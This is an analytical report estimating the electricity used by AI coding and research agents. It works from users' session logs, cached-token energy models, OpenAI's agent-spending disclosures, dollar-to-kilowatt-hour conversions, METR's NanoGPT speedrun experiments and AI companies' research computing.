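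Token use also varied a lot. The largest of the four runs typically used twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Developers' ratings of a task's difficulty only weakly predicted its token use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

Using more tokens did not reliably lead to more success. Runs that used many tokens often involved opening and editing the same files repeatedly. The models also used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved, a difference of about 2 million tokens per task for Kimi K2. An unsupervised automated researcher could waste a lot of electricity in the same way.

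To estimate electricity use from such token counts, Bistline and colleagues (2026) converted Google's figure into energy per token. Their white paper for the carbon-accounting company Watershed, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, assumes that the median prompt involved about 500 tokens and that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token. This gives 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens, which they multiply by 1.10 to account for the building's overhead.

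These factors are rough. If the median prompt had 1,000 tokens, both would be half as large. The 1.10 also seems to count the building's overhead twice, since Google's figure already includes it. Bistline and colleagues warn that fixed factors tend to underestimate agents' electricity use, because energy per token rises with context length. They give no separate default for cached tokens, although they note that treating cached text as new would overstate an agent's electricity use. Anyone applying the factors to an agent has to choose a value for cached tokens, and that choice can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

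### Two users' session logs

Couch studied logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which record how many tokens of each kind every request used. To convert these counts to electricity, he started from Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which were 0.3 Wh for a short query, 2.5 Wh for one with 10,000 input tokens, and 40 Wh for one with 100,000. He used the 40 Wh estimate because his sessions often reached Claude's limit of 200,000 tokens.

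Couch then divided the 40 Wh between 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens. Anthropic charged five times as much for output as for input, and he assumed that energy follows the same ratio. This gives the factors for fresh input and output that Bahi lists. Couch also based the cache figures on Anthropic's prices, setting cached tokens at a tenth of the fresh-input figure and newly stored text at 25% above it. He called the method napkin maths and said he had no idea whether the cache figures were reasonable.

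His median session had 24 requests and 592,000 tokens, and used an estimated 41 Wh. On a median day he used 1.3 kWh, or 54 W averaged over 24 hours. He typically programmed for a few hours a day with two or three agents running at once, and spent $15 to $20 on tokens, which works out to about 75 Wh per dollar.

In August 2026 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather published *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a larger study of his own use of Claude Code, in The Climate Brink. Over eight weeks, the 1,138 prompts he typed led to more than 14,000 requests to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these tokens were cached, and 0.4% were output. The high cached share is probably typical of agents. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) cites studies of agent sessions in which the cache supplied over 95% of the input at each step.

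Hausfather applied the Watershed factors and assumed that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a fresh one. He estimated that he had used 170 kWh, or 3.0 kWh a day, an average of 125 W. Each prompt took about 150 Wh, roughly 600 times Google's figure. On his heaviest day he used 11 kWh while several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis. His median session used about 0.6 kWh, 15 times as much as Couch's, mainly because it involved about 10 million tokens.

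The shares Hausfather reports are enough to check his range of 70 to 330 kWh. With the Watershed factors, the output and fresh input together use about 54 kWh. The 3.1 billion cached tokens add 11 kWh if each uses 1% as much electricity as a fresh token, 108 kWh at 10%, and 270 kWh at 25%. The totals are 65, 162 and 324 kWh, with the lowest and highest close to the ends of his range. Cached text accounts for a sixth of the electricity in the lowest case and five-sixths in the highest. Hausfather's results stayed within his range when he used Couch's factors or those of another tool, claude-carbon.

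Couch's estimate is almost as sensitive to the energy assumed for cached tokens. His totals imply that between 91% and 98% of the median session's tokens were cached, so the session would have used about 20 Wh if each cached token used 1% as much energy as a fresh one, and about 75 Wh if it used 25% as much.

Hausfather's average across all token types is 0.053 Wh per thousand tokens. At that rate, the 1.5 million more tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used per task than GPT-5 take about 80 Wh. Over a workday of 8 to 32 tasks, they add 0.6 to 2.6 kWh, or 27 to 106 W per worker. A project could therefore save a good deal of power by choosing a model that uses fewer tokens.

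### What a cached token costs

The 10% figure comes from Anthropic's prices, which don't necessarily reflect its energy use. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates energy from the work the chips have to do. It uses ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code logs, which contained 0.99 billion tokens, 94.8% of them cached.

Even with caching, the chips must read the stored results for the whole context each time the model writes a new token. A typical request in the log had 153,000 cached tokens and 389 tokens of output, so the chips had to read stored entries about 60 million times. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that this request took 11.5 Wh. It would have taken 0.66 Wh if using the cached text took no energy, and 30 Wh if the model had processed all of that text again.

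Their central estimate for the whole log is 248 kWh, with a range from 105 to 585 kWh. That is about 4.9 kWh per working day, or 204 W. The total would have been 37 kWh without the cached text and 456 kWh if all of that text had been processed afresh. In their model, a cached token therefore used about half as much electricity as a fresh one, twice the highest share that Hausfather considered. EcoLogits, an energy calculator that counts only output tokens, gives about 10 kWh for the same log.

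The 248 kWh is probably too high. Vartziotis and colleagues checked their method against measurements for requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, while the contexts in the log were more than a hundred times longer. They say their figures lie towards the high end of what is plausible. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 also suggests an overestimate. With 128,000 tokens of input for every thousand written, it gives about 0.04 Wh per thousand tokens, even though it assumes that the model processes all of the input afresh. The engineer's log averages 0.25 Wh per thousand, although nearly all of the text was cached. Larger models and older chips could explain part of the gap.

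The physical account still shows why no single percentage can be right for every agent. The energy used per cached token depends on how much the model writes while that token is in its context. An agent that reads a long file and replies with a short command uses little energy per cached token, whereas one that reasons at length with the same file in its context uses much more. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) examines coding agents on GitHub Copilot, whose median request has 68,000 tokens of context, about 93% of them cached. It estimates that reading the stored context takes 13 times as much energy as in an ordinary request, whether or not the text came from the cache. Caching saves only the energy of initially processing the text, but that saving can be large. In *Characterizing Performance-Energy Trade-offs of Large Language Models in Multi-Request Workflows*,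 reusing cached text cut the metered energy of an AI search system by up to a factor of 2.6.

The table shows how the daily estimates change with the energy assumed per cached token. The last column applies the Watershed factors to the engineer's log so the log can be compared with Hausfather's. The watts are averages over 24 hours.

| Cost of a cached token, relative to a fresh one | Couch, median day | Hausfather, average day | Engineer's log, average working day |
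|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 kWh (28 W) | 1.2 kWh (50 W) | 0.5 kWh (20 W) |
| 10% | 1.3 kWh (54 W) | 3.0 kWh (125 W) | 1.1 kWh (44 W) |
| 25% | 2.3 kWh (98 W) | 5.9 kWh (246 W) | 2.0 kWh (85 W) |

How an agent manages its memory also affects how much electricity it uses. In the engineer's longer sessions, the cached text per step grew more than fivefold from start to end, mostly because the agent carried over material from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with an empty context would have cut the total from 248 to 97 kWh. The real saving would be smaller, since the agent would have to look up some of the lost information again.

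The token counts are more reliable than the energy factors, but they are easy to get wrong. Claude Code's logs repeat the same usage record for different parts of one response, so adding up the lines roughly doubles the total. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the main log includes only the second agent's last request. In the engineer's log, this left out nine-tenths of the delegated tokens. Including them raised the energy estimate by only 5%, because the engineer's agent seldom delegated and mostly used small models when it did. The error could be much larger for an AI researcher that runs a team of agents.

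### From a user's day to an AI workday

All three logs come from agents that were helping one person. They give the energy per user-day, but nobody measured how much skilled human work the agents did. Hausfather's 3.0 kWh is the energy per human workday if his agents did one workday of human work each day, and the energy per workday rises to 6.0 kWh if they did half as much.

| Log | Half a workday done per day | One workday | Three workdays |
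|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, 1.3 kWh a day | 2.6 kWh (108 W) | 1.3 kWh (54 W) | 0.4 kWh (18 W) |
| Hausfather, 3.0 kWh a day | 6.0 kWh (250 W) | 3.0 kWh (125 W) | 1.0 kWh (42 W) |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, 4.9 kWh a day | 9.8 kWh (408 W) | 4.9 kWh (204 W) | 1.6 kWh (68 W) |

Token counts don't settle how much energy a workday takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* first assumed that a workday takes about 140 million tokens, then cut this to about 10 million based on data from real agent sessions. Hausfather's agents processed 57 million tokens a day, which is 0.4 workdays by the first figure and almost six by the second. At his average energy per token, a workday takes 7.4 kWh (310 W) by the first figure or 0.5 kWh (22 W) by the second. The 0.5 kWh figure is a sixth of the 3 kWh that 10 million tokens would take at 0.3 Wh per thousand, an average that suits an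 agent with 70% of its tokens cached. Hausfather's agents wrote about 230,000 tokens a day, so if a workday took 2.5 million written tokens, they did less than a tenth of one, and a full workday would need about 33 kWh (1,400 W).

An automated researcher would probably use more energy per workday than the agents in these logs did. The users chose the tasks, checked the results and could stop an agent that was making no progress. An AI system would have to do all of that itself, which would take more tokens. However, some of the logged work had little value, including games that Hausfather made with his daughter.

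The logs also leave out the computer that runs the agent's commands. Hausfather ignored his laptop, which draws about 50 W, because its electricity use over a working day is small compared with the 3 kWh used in a data centre. An automated researcher that needed a similar machine around the clock would use another 1.2 kWh a day, almost as much as Couch's agents used for model inference.

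## Estimates from what AI companies spend on agents

Session logs cover a few individuals. The best public record for a whole research organisation is OpenAI's disclosure of what its research staff's use of agents would cost at the prices it charges outside developers. Multiplying that cost by the electricity used per dollar gives the power that one researcher's agents need.

Spending is easier to compare across models than token counts, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which costs five times as much per token as Opus but often solves the same problem with fewer tokens, cancelling much of the difference. The weakness of using spending is that it is hard to convert to electricity. Two published calculations imply amounts of electricity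 per dollar that differ by a factor of about 15.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its figures cover most but not all agent use.

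OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report in November 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the report put the median researcher's spending on agents at $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers reached $23,000. The median had quadrupled in about two months, which fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

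OpenAI also measured the agents' running time, which was 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August and averaged 5.7 a day per researcher in October. Running time doesn't show how many extra workers the agents were equivalent to, because an agent can spend eight hours repeating a mistake or finish a person's day of work in twenty minutes.

Dividing $600 by 3.1 gives $190 for eight hours of agent runtime, but this combines a figure for the median researcher with one for the whole organisation, and heavy users pull the average far above the median. If the top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 each and the next two-fifths at least $600, the average was at least $940, even if everyone else used nothing. Eight hours of runtime therefore cost at least $300 at list prices, provided the spending and runtime figures cover the same use. If spending followed a lognormal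 distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities, the average was about $3,800 and eight hours cost about $1,200.

Some of this spending went on failed attempts. In October, agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every attempt uses the same amount of energy, each unaided success on the longer tasks takes the energy of nearly three attempts. The number of attempts per success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for checks on training runs and a 75% failure rate for complex inference code, so a success on the inference code takes about three times as many attempts. People can rescue some failures. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report.

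The dollar figures also differ from what the agents cost OpenAI, because list prices include a profit margin. Prices can change overnight while electricity use stays the same. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes price cuts of 80% for the model GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. If a researcher kept using Luna in the same way after the cut, an estimate of electricity use based on their spending would fall to a fifth of its earlier level. For a third model, OpenAI sells up to 2.5 times the normal speed at twice the price, and nothing suggests that energy use also exactly doubles. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index of token prices that fell from over $2 per million in June to 99 cents in early September. At those prices, $600 buys between 300 and 600 million tokens.

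### A calculation from dollars to kilowatt-hours

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* goes from tokens to electricity by way of money:

Energy per workday = tokens per workday × price per token × delivery-cost share × electricity share ÷ electricity price

The delivery-cost share is the part of the price that pays for running the model, rather than for profit, research or marketing. The electricity share is the part of that cost spent on power. The author gave each input a probability distribution and sampled from the distributions hundreds of times. Multiplying the inputs' averages gives the same result.

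| Input | Range | Average | Result so far, per workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per workday | 0.5 to 70 million | 12 million | 12 million tokens |
| Price per million tokens | $0.05 to $9 | $1.40 | $16.80 at list price |
| Delivery-cost share | 20 to 120% | 60% | $10.08 to run the model |
| Electricity share | 5 to 20% | 12% | $1.21 of electricity |
| Electricity price per kWh | $0.04 to $0.08 | $0.06 | 20 kWh |

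This is 840 W per worker. The original version assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700. With the same cost shares, that spending would have implied 840 kWh per workday, or 35 kW per worker, so the revision lowered the estimate by a factor of about 40.

The author made the change after a reader pointed out data from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts had compared their spending on Claude Opus 4.7 with the cost of human labour. The agents had turned spreadsheets into dashboards, drawn charts, built financial models and analysed company earnings. Using agents for work that would take an analyst eight hours cost roughly $7 to $30.

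SemiAnalysis put the average price of these tokens at $0.99 per million, although the list prices were $5 for input and $25 for output. The agents read about 300 tokens for every one they wrote, and over 90% of what they read came from the cache at $0.50 per million, so the average works out to about $1. At that price, a workday's spending buys 7 to 30 million tokens.

The distribution has a long upper tail because analysts' work may be unusually easy to automate. It divides easily into parts, relies heavily on cached text and is easy to check. Research and development could need more tokens per workday than making charts does. In METR's tests, a model needed an allowance of tens of millions of tokens to do tasks that take a person only a few hours.

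SemiAnalysis' total usage is another reason for caution. The firm uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee each month, or about 240 million per working day. If agents needed 12 million tokens to do one person's daily work, each employee's agents would be doing the work of 20 people. It's more likely that the firm's published examples show its agents at their best and that it gets less work from most of its tokens.

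According to the calculation, a billion AI workers would use about 5,000 TWh a year, around 15% of the world's electricity. This matches 20 kWh per workday if each worker does 250 workdays a year, as a person might. If each worker instead did a workday's work every 24 hours all year, the total would be about 7,400 TWh.

Other parts of the calculation are less consistent. It models the number of tokens with a PERT distribution, whose average is a sixth of the sum of the minimum, the maximum and four times the most likely value. The most likely value is set to 200,000 tokens, which is below the minimum of 500,000. Almost all of the 12 million average therefore comes from the assumed maximum of 70 million, divided by six. In the accompanying text, the range extends to around 100 million. That maximum would raise the average to 17 million tokens and the result to about 28 kWh.

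The long tails also raise the average well above the typical case. Multiplying the medians of the same distributions gives only about 10 kWh, or 420 W per worker.

A scenario in which AI does half the world's work by 2030 contains a larger error. It allows for 4,000 TWh of new electricity, calculates that 15 million tokens per workday would require 11,000 TWh, and concludes that average use must stay at around 10 million. At the same energy use per token, 10 million tokens would require about 7,300 TWh, so staying within 4,000 TWh would mean limiting average use to about 5.5 million.

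### Two figures for the electricity behind a dollar

The last three inputs determine how much electricity a dollar of AI use represents, regardless of the number of tokens. The author's most likely values for them, 60%, 11% and $0.06, give 1.1 kWh per dollar. Couch's study of his own coding sessions implies about 0.075 kWh per dollar.

The median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day in October corresponds to 180 kWh a day by Couch's figure, an average of 7.5 kW, and to 2,640 kWh a day by the cost-share figure, an average of 110 kW. A thousand researchers who each used that much would need 7.5 MW by the first estimate and 110 MW by the second.

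Neither figure comes from a measurement. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch set the energy of each kind of token in proportion to its price, so input, output and cached tokens all come to about 78 Wh per dollar at Opus 4.5 prices, and his logs have almost no effect on the ratio. The ratio depends mainly on his choice of Epoch AI's estimate for very long queries. The factors he worked out from shorter queries give only 22 to 40 Wh per dollar.

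Couch's ratio also depends on January 2026 prices. CloudZero's *Claude Opus 4.7 pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a 20% cut. The price of reading cached text fell by 60%, to $0.20. If the energy per token stayed the same, an agent with SemiAnalysis' mix of tokens would now use about 125 Wh per dollar.

### Checks against whole companies

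An AI company's accounts offer an independent test:

Energy per dollar = inference power × hours in the period ÷ revenue in the period

The chips that Denain and colleagues count as serving OpenAI's users in 2025 would draw about 720 MW at full load. This estimate leaves out the company's other chips because they weren't serving users. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion and its adjusted gross margin at 33%, which implies revenue of about $12.5 billion. Over a year, 720 MW is 6.3 TWh, or 500 Wh per dollar of revenue. If the chips drew 60 to 80% of their full power on average, it is 300 to 400 Wh per dollar.

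The cost figures support this estimate of OpenAI's power. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who puts the cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. If that is a yearly cost, $8.4 billion pays for 560 to 840 MW.

Couch made a similar check for Anthropic. At 75.5 Wh per dollar, annual revenue of about $10 billion implies roughly 85 MW of inference. Josh You of Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic had more than 1 GW of capacity and used more than 8% of it for inference, or over 80 MW. Because 80 MW is only a lower bound, its closeness to 85 MW doesn't rule out much higher energy use per dollar. If inference used 40% of a gigawatt, for example, the same revenue would imply 350 Wh per dollar.

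Patel's figures allow a second estimate for Anthropic, whose revenue he says has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. If that figure is also annual, each dollar of revenue corresponds to 175 Wh at full load, or 105 to 140 Wh at 60 to 80% load. This is the highest revenue per megawatt that Patel mentions, and a lower figure would mean more electricity per dollar.

| Basis | Electricity per dollar | Energy for $2,400 a day | Average power per human researcher |
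|---|---|---|---|
| Couch's token factors | 75 Wh | 180 kWh | 7.5 kW |
| Anthropic's highest revenue per megawatt | 105 to 140 Wh | 250 to 340 kWh | 10 to 14 kW |
| OpenAI's accounts for 2025 | 300 to 400 Wh | 720 to 960 kWh | 30 to 40 kW |
| Cost shares | 1,100 Wh | 2,640 kWh | 110 kW |

Both company checks fall between the two published figures, and the cost-share figure looks less accurate. Much of its excess comes from using two different electricity prices. The 11% share is based partly on a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $35 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power. If that site runs at full load all year, its operator pays about 15 cents per kWh. The calculation then converts cost to energy at 6 cents per kWh, which overstates the energy used by a factor of two and a half. At 6 cents, the site's power would cost about $530 million a year. If the building and its chips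 last four years, electricity is then about 6% of the total cost instead of 11%, and a dollar of AI use represents about 570 Wh.

Profit margins account for another large part of the gap. A delivery share of 60% means a gross margin of 40%, which was reasonable for 2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates a margin of about 30% for OpenAI while it was running GPT-5. Podcast Digest's *The Supply and Demand of AI Tokens* reports Patel's claim that Anthropic's margin has risen from 30-something percent at the start of 2026 to at least 72%. A 72% margin leaves a delivery share of 28%, which lowers the 570 Wh to about 260 Wh, and average draw of 60 to 80% lowers it further to between 160 and 210 Wh. With these corrections, the cost-share method comes within a factor of three of Couch's figure.

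Free users partly explain why OpenAI's accounts give a higher figure than Anthropic's. In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying subscribers, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. Serving the other users takes electricity but brings in little revenue. If they accounted for half of OpenAI's inference power, the figure for paid use would be 150 to 200 Wh per dollar. Subscriptions also raise the figure, since a heavy user may receive tokens whose list price far exceeds the monthly fee. OpenAI values its researchers' tokens at list price, so 300 to 400 Wh per dollar is probably too high for them. The revenue figures are also not exactly comparable, because the two companies account differently for tokens sold through cloud platforms, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*.

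Couch's figure is probably too low because it counts only busy chips. A company keeps spare capacity for peak hours, and an idle H100 draws about half as much power as a busy one. A fleet that is busy half the time therefore uses 1.5 times as much energy per token as one that is always busy, which alone would raise Couch's 75 Wh to about 113 Wh. Research agents could fill some of the quiet hours, when few customers are awake, and the tokens they generate then would add less to the power the company needs.

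A company that runs its researchers' agents at high speed, and so in small batches, could also use several times as much electricity per token as Couch assumed. But he started from an estimate for a 2024 model, and newer chips use less electricity per token.

The most plausible range for late 2026 seems to be 100 to 200 Wh per dollar at list prices. The median OpenAI researcher's agents would then use 240 to 480 kWh a day, or 10 to 20 kW on average, which is the all-in power of 7 to 13 H100s running around the clock. The uncertainty matters less while use is growing this fast, because at one doubling a month, power would grow from the lowest estimate, 7.5 kW, to the highest, 110 kW, in about four months.

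### Spending per AI workday

These figures are in kilowatts per human researcher. Converting them to power per AI worker requires knowing how much work the agents did for the money, which is even less certain than how much electricity they used.

In SemiAnalysis' examples, a workday costs $7 to $30. OpenAI's agents used at least $300 for every eight hours they ran in August. If they produced one workday of useful work in that time, it cost at least ten times as much as in those examples. At $1 to $2 per million tokens, $300 buys 150 to 300 million tokens, more than the 140 million that *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* abandoned as too high. But OpenAI's agents may work many times faster than people, in which case each workday of useful work cost less than $300.

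OpenAI's November report includes a survey of 101 people that gives a rough idea of what the agents are worth. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months with frontier agents. If this means six researchers with agents would get as much done as ten without, each researcher's agents supply two-thirds of a workday per day. At $2,400 a day per researcher, the agents then cost $3,600 for each full workday they supply.

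| Evidence | Cost of a workday | At 75 Wh per dollar | At 150 Wh per dollar | At 1,100 Wh per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis' examples | $7 to $30 | 0.5 to 2.3 kWh (22 to 94 W) | 1.1 to 4.5 kWh (44 to 188 W) | 7.7 to 33 kWh (320 to 1,375 W) |
| Eight hours of agent runtime at OpenAI | At least $300 | 23 kWh (940 W) | 45 kWh (1,875 W) | 330 kWh (13.8 kW) |
| OpenAI staff survey | $3,600 | 270 kWh (11 kW) | 540 kWh (23 kW) | 3,960 kWh (165 kW) |

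The survey row could easily be wrong, because it combines one group's median answer to a hypothetical question with another group's median spending, and people may misjudge how much their tools help them. Still, a workday could conceivably cost a hundred times more at OpenAI than in SemiAnalysis' examples. SemiAnalysis picked tasks that its agents had finished, while OpenAI's figure includes failed attempts, duplicated work and experiments that led nowhere. OpenAI's researchers also presumably don't pay for their own tokens, so they have little reason to stop adding agents when each extra one contributes only a little. Extra agents may also contribute little because something else limits the research, and OpenAI names computing power as one such constraint.

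The estimated power for a million automated researchers depends more on what their work costs (the rows) than on the energy used per dollar (the columns). At 150 Wh per dollar, they need between 44 and 188 MW if their work is as cheap as SemiAnalysis' examples, and about 23 GW if it costs as much as the survey implies.

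## Electricity for the experiments that AI researchers run

The spending figures for OpenAI's agents cover only the tokens they read and wrote. An automated analyst or programmer needs little other computing, because a spreadsheet or a software test runs on an ordinary processor. An automated AI researcher also has to test ideas, often by training models. This requires additional AI chips, which can use far more electricity than the chips that run the researcher.

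Few measurements of AI agents include the computing used for their experiments. According to METR, two well-known tests of research ability, its own RE-Bench and OpenAI's PaperBench, left it out when comparing agents' results with their spending.

### An agent with 32 chips

In July 2026, METR published a study that counted both. METR ran six agents, each built on a different model, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each agent started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and had up to $10,000 to spend on tokens and chips over five days.

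Each agent had continuous access to four servers with eight H100s each. At 1.5 kW per chip, the 32 chips draw up to 48 kW, or 1,152 kWh a day. The Epoch AI documentation on chip users gives 1,453 W per H100 before cooling, which would bring the total to 56 kW with 20% added for the building. The same computing on Blackwell chips would need about 32 kW.

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, which gives a rough check on how busy the chips were. At $2 per H100-hour, that share of a $10,000 budget pays for 3,500 to 4,500 chip-hours, about as many as 32 chips use when running for five days (3,840). At $4 an hour, it pays for half as many. The average draw was therefore probably between 22 and 48 kW.

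The experiments' share of the electricity was even larger than their share of the cost. At those prices, H100s use 375 to 750 Wh per dollar of rental, whereas tokens probably take 100 to 200 Wh per dollar. If tokens took 150 Wh per dollar, experiments used 85 to 98% of these agents' electricity.

The agents achieved little with it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The improvements that the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found all disappeared when METR repeated the tests.

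To compare this with human work, METR asked two of the contest's most productive contributors how long their records had taken, and had a language model estimate the effort behind the rest. A 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then calculated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. Agents do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

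At the horizon, an AI workday costs the same as a human one, which is $1,200 at METR's assumed wage. Experiments account for $840 to $1,080 of this, which buys 420 to 540 chip-hours at $2 each. Those experiments use 630 to 810 kWh, or 26 to 34 kW per worker averaged over 24 hours. At $4 per chip-hour, they would use half as much electricity. The tokens add 0.8 to 2.3 kW.

METR warns that its estimate of human effort could be far off. A different estimate would change how many workdays an agent can deliver before a person becomes cheaper, but not the cost of a workday at that point. If a 1% improvement takes $10,000 of labour, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $14,400, or 12 workdays. If it takes $1,000, the horizon is $120, which pays for less than an hour of human work.

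Beyond the horizon, each extra kilowatt-hour produced much less improvement. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300, so if it used its whole budget, two-thirds of the money went on the last 0.2 percentage points. With all 32 chips at full power for five days, its total gain took about 1,840 kWh per AI workday (77 kW per worker), and GPT-5.5's took 2,760 kWh (115 kW per worker). The contest's maintainer would accept only some of the changes, worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes raises the power per worker to 128 kW for Opus 4.8 and 230 kW for GPT-5.5.

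### How much of that was waste

METR thinks its set-up was probably inefficient, because agents with constant access to so many chips ran more experiments than they needed. METR's figures support this. One timed training run takes less than a minute and a half on eight H100s and uses 0.29 kWh. Results vary enough from run to run to hide a small gain, so METR told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, which together use 2.3 kWh. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. Testing each one eight times would use about 1,500 kWh for timed training, a quarter of what 32 chips use in five days at full power. Start-up time, further repeats or idle chips would have to account for the rest.

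In earlier versions of the runs, each agent had only one node, which draws 12 kW. Moving to four nodes quadrupled the power for experiments and shortened the waits between them, which let the agents think about twice as fast, as measured by their spending on tokens. METR also had the impression that the agents' experiments became slightly more ambitious. The faster pace may be worth the extra power to a company in a hurry, but it is a poor use of scarce electricity.

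People used much less electricity than the agents. Contributors to the speedrun commonly worked on a single H100 or a free online service, and rented a full node only for final tests. METR interviewed two contributors, who had set 25 records between them and had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chip time for those records. Judging by the six they described in detail, each record took about three workdays, so they spent $80 to $107 per workday. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 60 to 80 kWh, about a tenth of what the agents needed at the horizon. An AI worker that experimented this sparingly would need 2.5 to 3.3 kW for its experiments.

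The electricity used for experiments depends on the idea as well as the researcher. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours looking at data and the model's internal behaviour, then three to five hours tuning the change on an H100. That much tuning takes at most 7.5 kWh. The idea for another record came from an existing paper, and nearly all the work was tuning.

Research on leading models can need much larger tests. METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on training before anyone can judge an improvement to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A $1 million test at $2 per chip-hour uses 750,000 kWh, as much as 2.6 million runs of the NanoGPT record. A researcher who ordered one such test a month would need an average of about 1 MW.

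### Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's human researchers had 616,000 H100-equivalents for training and experiments in 2025, or 56% of the company's 1.1 million. At 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, this computing needs 924 MW.

The number of people who share this computing is less clear. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes a research company of about 500 people with some 300 projects. Dividing the computing among 500 people gives about 1,230 H100-equivalents and 1,850 kW per researcher. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in total in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Dividing by 4,500 gives 137 H100-equivalents and 205 kW each, which is too low for a researcher because many employees work in areas such as sales. The true figure depends on how many engineers and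 managers outside Chen's 500 count as research staff.

| Research and training computing at OpenAI, 2025 | H100-equivalents per person | Energy per day | Average power per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared among 500 core researchers | 1,230 | 44,400 kWh | 1,850 kW |
| Shared among all 4,500 employees | 137 | 4,900 kWh | 205 kW |

These figures assume that the chips run at full power. At a typical 60 to 80% of capacity, the averages would be 1,110 to 1,480 kW per core researcher and 123 to 164 kW per employee.

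Research power per employee looks similar for the industry as a whole. The five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI explorer. If half of these went to research, as at OpenAI, and the companies together employed about 10,000 people, as Epoch AI roughly guessed, each employee had about 310 H100-equivalents, which draw about 460 kW.

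Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $11.6 billion. If its gross margin was 72%, as Dylan Patel says, serving customers cost at most $3.2 billion. As a rough estimate, that would leave at least $2.4 billion, or 42% of the computing budget, for research and training. At Patel's price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, this quarterly spending would pay for 630 to 940 MW, close to OpenAI's research power in 2025.

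Computing per person seems to be rising. If half of OpenAI's power goes to research, the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025 comes to about 210 kW for each of its 4,500 employees, before cooling. OpenAI plans to employ about 8,000 people by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that the company will have 5 to 6 GW by then. With the same split, research power per employee would rise to between 310 and 375 kW.

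### Experiments and final training runs

Research computing includes the long training runs for the models a company releases. A company needs roughly the same number of those runs whether it has a thousand researchers or a million, so their electricity use shouldn't count as experiment power that grows with the workforce.

Evidence suggests that final training runs use less than half of research computing. Chen says that more of OpenAI's computing goes to exploration than to training the final model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reaches the same conclusion from evidence that emerged when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. If exploration takes just over half of OpenAI's research computing, it draws at least 920 kW per core researcher, or 100 kW per employee.

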